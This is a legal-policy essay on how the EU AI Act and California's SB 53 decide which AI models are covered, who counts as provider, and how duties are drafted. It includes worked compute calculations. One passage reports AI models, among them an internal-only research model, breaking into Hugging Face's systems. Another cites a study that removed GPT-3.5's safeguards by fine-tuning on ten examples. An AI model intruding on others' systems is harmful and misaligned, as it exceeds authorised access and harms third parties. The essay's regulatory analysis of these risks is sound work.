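| Component rule and the 1998 Act | Clear for implant materials; doubtful for AI models | Usually the maker of the finished product | Supply a sound component that meets specifications | Usually nothing, though outside the Act the defence can be costly | Through court rulings or new legislation |

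## Deciding which models the law covers

The criterion drafters choose for defining covered models affects how easily a provider can tell whether the law covers its model. The main options are the product's purpose, the model's capabilities, the computing power used to train it, the company's size, and whether an authority has listed the model.

Purpose works well as a criterion for medical software, but the provider of a general-purpose model can describe its purpose however it likes. Capability is closest to what legislators worry about, but a provider learns what its model can do only by testing it. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a less accurate guide to danger, but engineers plan it in advance, so the provider knows before training starts whether the law will cover the model. Company size is also easy to check from revenue and user numbers,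 but these indicate little about a particular model. A list of covered models gives the clearest answer, but it works only if the authority notices a dangerous model in time.

Most statutes combine these criteria. The AI Act uses a capability test, treats compute as evidence of capability, and lets the European Commission designate further models. California combines compute with revenue.

### The AI Act's definition

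Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different downstream products. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. It does not specify how much generality is significant or how many tasks make a wide range.

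The European Commission tried to fill the gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Henna Virkkunen presented them as "providing legal certainty", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission decided that it could not list every task a general-purpose model must be able to do, so it set a threshold for training compute instead. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is based on a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act), which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) should usually count. Training a model of that size on a large amount of data typically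 takes about 10²³ FLOP.

The test is only indicative. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech meets the test but falls outside the definition, because transcription is a narrow task. A chess model trained with the same compute doesn't meet the test. A music generator does, because sung lyrics count as speech, but it also falls outside the definition if it can only generate music. A model below the compute threshold can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

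The Commission's examples show how rough the compute threshold is. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which puts it below the threshold. Another has 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on far more text. The recital's figure of a billion parameters would have given the opposite result in both cases.

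The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²², as the law firm Freshfields notes. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models in its sample, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover. Even so, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the higher threshold when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be above it, The Stack reported. Outsiders may have to guess whether those 126 exceed the threshold, but the developers should know from their own records.

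The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers can still rely on them more than banks could rely on the guidance note in *Rosneft*, because only the Commission enforces these duties and it has announced that it will follow the guidelines. Providers cannot rely on them in the same way against compensation claims, because the guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law.

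### The systemic-risk presumption

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since a provider could hardly apply this test before training, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still includes this threshold.

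Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will cross it. In practice this often means before training has finished. The guidelines expect a provider to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and to report it to two significant figures with an explanation of the method. If the estimate is below the line, the provider has to keep counting. Any further training it does on the model belongs to the same model for legal purposes, so a model can cross the line after release. (A company that modifies someone else's model faces a different compute test.)

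A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks. The provider carries the burden of proof and will usually need benchmark results or forecasts of them. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because they are a way of meeting the duties and the underlying risk remains. The duties still apply after the provider files an objection and, if the Commission agrees with it, end when the Commission informs the provider.

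This rebuttal should become easier over time. The Commission's standard for "most advanced" changes as the leading models improve, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls further behind them each year but stays above the fixed compute threshold. Its provider has a good argument but can't be sure it will succeed, and must comply while waiting for a decision.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the number of registered users and the training compute. The provider's duties then begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. Similarly, an exporter of an unlisted product needs a licence only after being notified by letter. If a provider crosses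 the 10²⁵ threshold and does not notify the Commission, its duties still date from the crossing, and the Commission can fine it for failing to notify. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets.

### Revenue and user tests

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets its compute threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

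A company can answer both questions from its own records, and the revenue test spares small developers work that they might struggle to pay for. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train one of the most capable models and owe only the lighter duties, while a competitor with a weaker model might owe the full set because an affiliate has high advertising revenue.

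The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, sets its threshold by number of users rather than training compute. The Commission designates a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. Under the AI Act, the duties begin as soon as a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, with no adjustment period, although a company that planned the training run will have expected to cross the threshold.

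A threshold based on user numbers would cover a modest model that half of Europeans consult about their health. But user numbers come too late for a law that requires testing before release, because a model has no users until then. The law firm Slaughter and May, in its briefing *The EU AI Act* (2026), sees the platform law's tiers reflected in the AI Act and doubts that such tiers suit a field that changes so quickly.

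### Calculating training compute

For many language models, the estimate takes one line. The guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct it takes about four more.

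Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens takes about 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Test | 70 billion parameters (6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 400 billion parameters (3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| EU indication of a general-purpose model (10²³) | Above | Above |
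| EU presumption of systemic risk (10²⁵) | Below | Above |
| California frontier model (10²⁶) | Below | Below |

The larger model therefore has the EU's heaviest duties and is not a frontier model in California, whatever its developer earns.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A lawyer who put the total parameter count into the formula would get about 6 × 10²⁵ and notify the European Commission. Counting only the parameters used for each token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold.

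Providers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At the speed and utilisation the European Commission assumes in one of its examples, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

Deciding which operations to count takes more judgment than adding them up. For the 10²³ threshold, a provider counts only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it also counts all other operations that contributed to the model's capabilities, such as those used to generate private training data, including data it later discarded. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments that contributed only to what its staff learned.

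The guidelines also allow compute estimates to be off by 30 percent either way. Neither model in the table is close enough to an EU threshold for this to matter. Doubt arises only for estimates between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a good result by the standard for legal certainty in *Rosneft*.

### How a numerical line fails

A clear compute threshold can still misclassify models. A developer can get around it through distillation, which transfers much of a large "teacher" model's ability to a small "student" model by training the student on the teacher's answers. The guidelines don't count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total. Slaughter and May warn that capable students could therefore escape the systemic-risk rules.

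Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of private training text for an 8-billion-parameter student model, which trains on 15 trillion tokens in total. Training the student takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the text also counts, and takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP at two operations per parameter for each token. The total is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the EU threshold.

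A developer can also use the compute later, when the model runs, by letting the model reason longer before answering or by generating many answers and picking the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute at run time. These figures are only illustrative, but there is a legal gap, because the training thresholds Ansari surveys do not mention run-time compute.

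The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a level of capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. At the highest rate, it would have taken less than 10²³ FLOP, the threshold for general-purpose models.

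Slaughter and May point out that the threshold may cover too many models and still miss some dangerous ones. As companies train with more compute, more models exceed 10²⁵, and the Commission could end up supervising dozens of them under a regime that legislators designed for a few. A specialised model for finding software vulnerabilities or for biological research might be very dangerous yet escape the systemic-risk rules entirely, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

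*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari would keep them as an initial filter and use other tools to govern what happens after training. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but defends it as reasonably easy to estimate. The law also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary.

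The case for using training compute as a filter is stronger than critics allow, because the alternatives offer less certainty. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), for example, proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute. This would probably track capability better, but run-time compute changes with every customer and every question, whereas a provider chooses its training budget once. A provider might cross such a threshold because a customer asked the model to think for longer, and no company could calculate run-time compute for a model whose weights anyone can download.

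Designation by capability handles the exceptions with less loss of legal certainty. Providers below the line can plan on the lighter duties, since the heavier ones begin only when the Commission tells a provider that it has judged its model unusually powerful. The weakness is that the Commission first has to find out how powerful the model is. The provider of the distilled student has nothing to notify, so the Commission would depend on its scientific panel, its own tests, or an incident.

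### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI found in its technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. The incident made urgent the old question of whether the AI Act applies to a model that only the developer's own staff can use.

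SB 53 defines a developer by training, so coverage doesn't depend on whether a model is released. It also expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The AI Act has no such explicit requirement, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, examines the arguments for and against reading the Act to cover internal deployment.

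The case against coverage starts with the Act's different wording for AI systems and general-purpose models. The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, the same article mentions only placing on the market. Legislators presumably intended this difference. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes research and development before market release. According to Recital 97, the duties also do not apply to a company's own model when it is used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

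One reply is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act defines it by reference to supply for use in a commercial activity, even free of charge, and a developer's own research is part of its business. The Commission's guidelines partly follow this reading by treating a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Pistillo is wary of going much further, because it would leave almost no difference between the two phrases.

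Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive. Employees usually use a model through a coding agent or some other tool, which is an AI system. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, most internal models come under the Act through the systems that contain them. The argument's weak point is that a recital helps courts interpret the articles of an EU law but cannot override them.

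Even then, the Act exempts models and systems that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts testing and development work before any deployment. Pistillo concludes that the Act otherwise covers internal deployment. The hardest case may be a model that helps to design its own successor. The company can call this work scientific research, but the argument weakens if its legal department uses the same model to review contracts. A company that keeps a model away from its European staff has a stronger argument that the Act does not apply, unless it uses the system's output in the EU.

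If a company plans to release a model, its duties already apply during development, so the dispute is mainly about models that it never intends to sell or has not decided whether to sell, which may include its best ones. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before release, and cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Until a court rules, a cautious provider would treat internal deployment in the EU as covered. A provider that relies on the narrower reading can cite respectable arguments but risks a fine.

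### AGI as a legal category

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a category, but some campaigners want governments to ban it. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, because nobody could prove that a system met that definition until it was too late to enforce the ban. The essay recommends precise limits on the steps that lead to danger, like those in nuclear treaties, and strict liability for crossing them.

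The objection defeats a definition that requires extinction to have happened. If the definition adds "could" or "potentially", a regulator may act on a forecast instead. But experts disagree widely about which systems could cause extinction, so a provider would have to guess what the regulator would predict. According to the essay, companies would also exploit any vagueness.

A definition based on capability avoids this problem but is hard to apply. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Legislators who used this wording would have to decide which tasks to include, which people to compare the AI with, whether to count jobs by number or by wages, and how much supervision an autonomous system may receive. Companies have also turned to outsiders to settle the question. In October 2025, when rights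 under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still depended on AGI, the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI had achieved it.

A panel can settle a contract after the event, but it is much less useful to a developer that must know, before spending billions on a training run, whether the resulting model will be illegal. Campaigners can still call a ban an "AGI" ban if the statute relies on something measurable. The American assault weapons ban of 1994, for example, had an imprecise name but limited new magazines to ten rounds.

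Several draft international agreements use compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Their limits for outright prohibition are 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. The strictest would prohibit even the 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example, while the two most permissive would allow both models. Under any of these limits, a provider would know before training began whether its model was prohibited. The limits would have to fall as training became more efficient, however, and *The Closing Window* warns that the approach would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

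## Deciding who counts as the provider

A developer may know that the law covers its model and still be unsure who must meet the law's requirements once other companies build on it. Suppose a retailer sorts job applications with an AI tool bought from a small software firm. The firm uses a language model that another company trained, which it accesses through a cloud company and has fine-tuned on old applications. If the tool marks down older applicants, the cause could be the original training data, the fine-tuning, the software firm's instructions or the retailer's choice of cut-off score.

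### What each company knows and controls

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, while a system is what people use, such as a chatbot, with an interface, instructions and filters around one or more models. The duties for general-purpose AI fall on the model's provider, and the duties for high-risk uses fall mainly on the system's provider. If FoloToy had sold its bear in the EU, it would probably have been the provider of the system, and OpenAI or Mistral the provider of the model inside.

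| Company | What it controls | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, training method, which requests the model refuses | What customers build, and whom it affects |
| Cloud host | Access to the model, extra tools | How the developer trained the model |
| Downstream modifier | The data and method of further training | The original training data |
| Application builder | Instructions, connected documents, filters, advertising | The model's known faults, unless someone passes them on |
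| Deployer | Who uses the system, and for which decisions | Almost everything inside it |

Contracts usually link only neighbours in this chain. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, Schnurr (2026) points out that a builder who reaches a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud company and perhaps none with the model's developer. Microsoft's Copilot has used OpenAI's models, so a firm that builds a hiring tool on Copilot may have no direct way to ask OpenAI anything. AI agents make the chain longer. An agent may call a search engine during a task, and the search company may never learn that it has supplied part of a high-risk system.

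### Developers or users: the argument of 2021 to 2023

The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by the risk of its use. The Council and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timeline. The argument for leaving model developers out was that their customers would put pressure on them anyway. For example, a small company that had to prove its hiring tool safe would buy only from developers who gave it enough information and guarantees to do so.

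The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) examined the terms of use of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed any warranty of quality or accuracy, and excluded most kinds of damages. Most capped any remaining liability at the price paid or at $200 or less. Anthropic's terms went furthest, requiring business customers to indemnify it against practically any claim connected with their access, even if they had followed the rules. The Institute thought that small customers would lack the bargaining power to change these terms.

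The study is good evidence of what developers offered in October 2023. It is weaker evidence against the theory, because no customer yet had duties under the Act and so few had a reason to insist on better terms. A stronger argument for binding developers is that one developer can usually fix a fault at the source more cheaply than a thousand customers can each work around it, as Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. This is persuasive for a model that writes insecure code, but much less so for a retailer's decision to let a chatbot reject people, which the developer may never hear about.

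The final Act places obligations on both model providers and the companies that build on their models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the information that providers must give these companies, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data.

### Becoming a provider by changing the purpose

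Responsibility for a system can also move after its release. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

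The earlier provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. REACH shifts responsibility in a similar way, but a company that buys a chemical has a safety data sheet to compare its own use against.

In the clearest case discussed by Schnurr (2026) in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a company licenses a general chatbot, writes a prompt template, feeds in a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even though it hasn't changed the chatbot's code. Schnurr finds two other cases unclear. In one, a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and the HR department ranks candidates by hand but uses the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. In the other, university teachers ask an assistant for sample solutions and then grade students' answers against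 them. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn a great many ordinary users into providers.

Hacker and Holweg are much less hesitant. They argue that an employer becomes a provider as soon as its HR department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for a first screening, even if people check the results. Screening is closer to a hiring decision than summarising is, but an employee can move from summarising to screening with a single follow-up question.

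In an example from CEE Legal Matters, a company has become a provider without noticing, which could come out when a rejected applicant requests their personal data under EU data protection law and learns that an AI system helped make the decision. Hacker and Holweg think companies can easily avoid the problem if their staff know the list of high-risk uses. That seems optimistic given a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their employer had prohibited.

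An agent's purpose may change without anyone changing it. For example, an agent connected to a company's internal systems could start contributing to decisions about promotions even though nobody deployed it for that. Article 25 assigns the provider role to someone who changed the purpose, and Schnurr doubts that this suits a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

The rule on substantial modification is easier to apply because a change can be compared with an earlier assessment. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, it must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A later change is substantial only if it was not foreseen in that assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A retailer has very likely become the provider if it takes a tool assessed for entry-level hiring, uses it to judge promotions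 and adds an analysis of candidates' videos. Lowering the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page is a doubtful case, but a lawyer can at least check what the assessment covered. A general-purpose chatbot has no such assessment to compare a new use with.

Companies now have until 2 December 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

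### Disclaiming high-risk uses

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit a company's ability to avoid the duties of a high-risk provider by banning high-risk uses in its terms of service. If a provider presents its system as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the banned use. A company whose terms forbid use in recruitment while its sales page demonstrates CV sorting would therefore be the provider of a high-risk system.

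The law firm DLA Piper (2026) instead holds that the user of a multi-purpose tool, not the general-purpose provider, defines its intended purpose. This view is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines "intended purpose" as the use intended "by the provider". But it describes fairly well what happens under Article 25 once a customer has changed the purpose.

A valid ban also frees the original provider from having to help the new one. Normally, the original provider must supply technical documentation and information about known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A retailer whose employee ignores the ban could then have to assess a system without any right to see its documentation.

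The retailer's status may even depend on the developer's advertising, so the retailer's lawyer would have to review that advertising to determine who the provider is. If the advertising is consistent with the developer's ban, the retailer becomes the provider. If it undermines the ban, the system was high-risk from the start and the developer was already its provider. The retailer is then arguably only a deployer, since the change-of-purpose rule covers systems that were not already high-risk.

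CEE Legal Matters also considers what would happen if OpenAI banned CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients. Would all of ChatGPT be high-risk, or only the version those clients use? Treating that version as a separate system seems sensible, since otherwise every other customer would take on duties because of a deal it knew nothing about.

### The one-third test for modified models

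Article 25 deals with systems, and the Act does not specify when a company that modifies a *model* becomes its provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it compares the computing power used for the modification with the computing power used to train the original:

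C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. If the number of parameters stays the same, a modifier has to train on about a third as many tokens as the original developer did to reach it, based on the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D.

For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold for a modifier to become a provider is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens. A fine-tune of 10²³ FLOP, which uses about 42 billion tokens, is a substantial project for most companies but only 1/120 of the threshold.

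Removing a model's safety behaviour takes far less compute than the threshold. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples for less than $0.20. Training the 400-billion-parameter model on ten examples of 1,000 tokens each, repeated ten times, would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one 50-millionth of the threshold.

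The guidelines leave a little room to cover such cases, because the compute threshold is only indicative and the loss of safety behaviour could count as a significant change in systemic risk. But the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, so a modifier can reasonably rely on that threshold alone. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach it and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

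A modifier that counts as a provider must document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it has to use a substitute threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

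| Original model | Line if the modifier knows the original compute | Line if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters (6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 400 billion parameters (3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The substitute threshold is much stricter, especially for the smaller model. A company that fine-tunes that model with 10²³ FLOP has no provider duties if it knows the original model's training compute, but becomes a provider if it doesn't. A developer can therefore change its customer's legal status by withholding the figure, and a careful customer will ask for it before starting to train.

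The Commission's final rules for modifiers also omit a safeguard that was in its preliminary proposal. According to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if its work took the combined compute over 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. Under the final rules, if one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an independent company adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the second company has used only 22 percent of the original compute, so it does not become a provider.

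### A test that also looks at consequences

*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2026) lists fine-tuning among the issues that may create loopholes in the Act. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. The original developer did not make the change and may not know about it. A chatbot is not in itself a high-risk system, however hateful its output, so unless the company counts as a provider, nobody has to assess the modified model.

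One proposal ranks modifications from light (prompts and settings) to heavy (distillation) and applies a two-part test. A modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold is presumed to be a provider. A modifier below the threshold carries out a "consequence scan", a structured check of what could go wrong and who might suffer, and becomes a provider if the scan reveals major new risks.

| Modification | One-third test alone | Hacker and Holweg's test |
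|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions for a chatbot | Not a provider | Usually not a provider |
| Letting the model look up documents in an ordinary company archive | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| Letting it look up sensitive nuclear safety data | Not a provider | Provider, if the scan finds a major risk |
| Small fine-tune on biased or hateful data | Not a provider | Provider |
| Further training on people's ratings of its answers | Depends on compute | Usually a provider |
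| Altering the weights to remove refusals | Almost never a provider | Provider, unless strong evidence shows the risk is under control |

The hybrid test reaches better results in the dangerous cases but makes the law a good deal less certain. "Major risk" has no numerical threshold, and a small company has to judge it correctly before it knows whether it is a provider. Hacker and Holweg themselves stress that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, so a company with harmless-looking data might do a careful scan and still miss a risk.

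The Commission could cover much of the gap by adding a narrower rule to the one-third test, treating anyone who deliberately removes a model's safety behaviour as a provider, however much compute they use. People generally know when they are doing this, much as the file-sharing companies in *Grokster* knew they were seeking users who would infringe copyright. The rule would not cover people who damage safety behaviour by accident, and it would deter only modifiers whom the authorities could find.

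### When responsibility and causation come apart

Hacker and Holweg want whoever caused a fault to be responsible for it. They propose keeping a copy of the unmodified model and running the same tests on both versions. If an insurance chatbot discriminates only after fine-tuning, the modifier is responsible. If the original discriminates just as much, the original provider is responsible, and if the modifier has made an existing fault worse, both may be. They suggest a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference copies for these comparisons.

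This comparison works well when the modifier has added the fault, but less well when the modifier has removed a barrier. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, and a fine-tuned version explains it. The comparison puts all the blame on the modifier, even though the model learned the biology in its original training and the developer could have foreseen that someone would remove the refusals. Under the one-third test, however, the same modifier has no provider duties.

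Harm can also come from combining AI systems, even when nobody made a bad change. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and a second, from another vendor, monitors them on the ward afterwards. The second system uses the first one's score to set how sensitive its alarms are. The first vendor retrains its system on newer data under a plan that the original assessment covered, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may miss a patient who is getting worse.

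The first vendor made a lawful improvement, and the second did nothing. The hospital connected the two systems and could best have tested them together, but it is unclear whether connecting them makes it responsible for the combination. (Who counts as the manufacturer when an injured patient sues is a separate question, for product liability law.)

### Openly released weights

A developer that uploads a model to a public repository is the model's provider, and the company that runs the repository is not. If the release is genuinely open, the developer does not have to draw up technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. These exemptions do not apply to systemic-risk models.

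Under the guidelines, a model counts as open only if the developer publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use, and lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without payment. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. Hosting the model exclusively on a website that shows advertisements counts as charging for it. Developers may still include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights.

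These exemptions are hard to reconcile with Article 25, which requires a company that builds a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier about the information and help the company needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. An open developer may therefore owe no standard documentation to companies that build on its model, but still need a written agreement with any that build a high-risk system, including those that downloaded the weights without telling the developer.

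Open release also makes it clear who modified the model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the guidelines suggest that which of the two counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights. A developer that keeps the weights can also inspect the training examples and refuse the job, but it can't do either once it has published the weights.

### What contracts can settle

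Companies can decide by contract who supplies documentation, who tests what, who warns whom about faults, and who reimburses whom after a fine or a claim. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, which would help small firms that cannot negotiate their own. For rebranded systems, Article 25 expressly leaves in place agreements that allocate the duties differently.

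A contract cannot bind people who never signed it. A rejected job applicant is not a party to a software firm's agreement with a cloud company, and a regulator can pursue whichever company the law makes the provider, whatever the contract says. A promise of reimbursement also depends on the promising company's ability to pay, so a small toymaker's promise would give a model developer little protection against a large claim.

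In one situation, a developer's statement can shift the statutory duties to a customer. If the developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes the EU market, a customer that nevertheless builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider of the model itself. The customer must then publish a summary of training data it may never have seen.

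## Writing duties that a provider can follow

A company may know that the law covers its model and treats the company as the provider, but still be unsure what it has to do. How unsure it is depends largely on how specific the drafter makes the duty. "Encrypt the model's weights whenever they are in storage" gives an engineer a clear instruction but may soon be out of date. A broader duty, such as "Keep the model secure", will last for decades but leaves the engineer to work out how much security is enough.

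### Rules and principles

The first instruction is a rule, because its content is fixed before anyone acts. The second is a principle, because a regulator or court decides afterwards what it required. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American law professor Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two, calling principles "standards". A rule costs more to write than a principle, because somebody has to investigate the problem first. But under a principle, each company has to pay for advice on what it means, and each official or judge has to work out its meaning again. The better choice therefore depends largely on how often people will apply the law before it changes.

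Suppose a regulator worries that AI models will help people make biological weapons. It could pay scientists to write a fixed test with set questions and a pass mark, or it could simply require "adequate testing". Say the rule costs 10 units to write and 0.1 each time someone applies it, and the principle costs 1 to write and 0.5 to apply. For n applications:

Cost of the rule = 10 + 0.1n

Cost of the principle = 1 + 0.5n

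The rule and the principle cost the same at n = 22.5, and above that the rule is cheaper. After 100 applications, the rule has cost 20 and the principle 51. But if better models make the test useless after 10 applications, the rule has cost 11 and the principle 6. A regulator that had to rewrite the test after every 10 applications would spend 110 over 100 applications, more than twice the cost of the principle.

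These numbers are invented, but it is possible to estimate roughly how often a rule would be applied under the AI Act's systemic-risk duties. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the detailed safety commitments state that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would owe these duties. If ten providers each ran the test twice a year, the rule would be applied 20 times a year. It would then have to last more than 13 months to be worth writing, and many tests of AI capabilities go out of date sooner.

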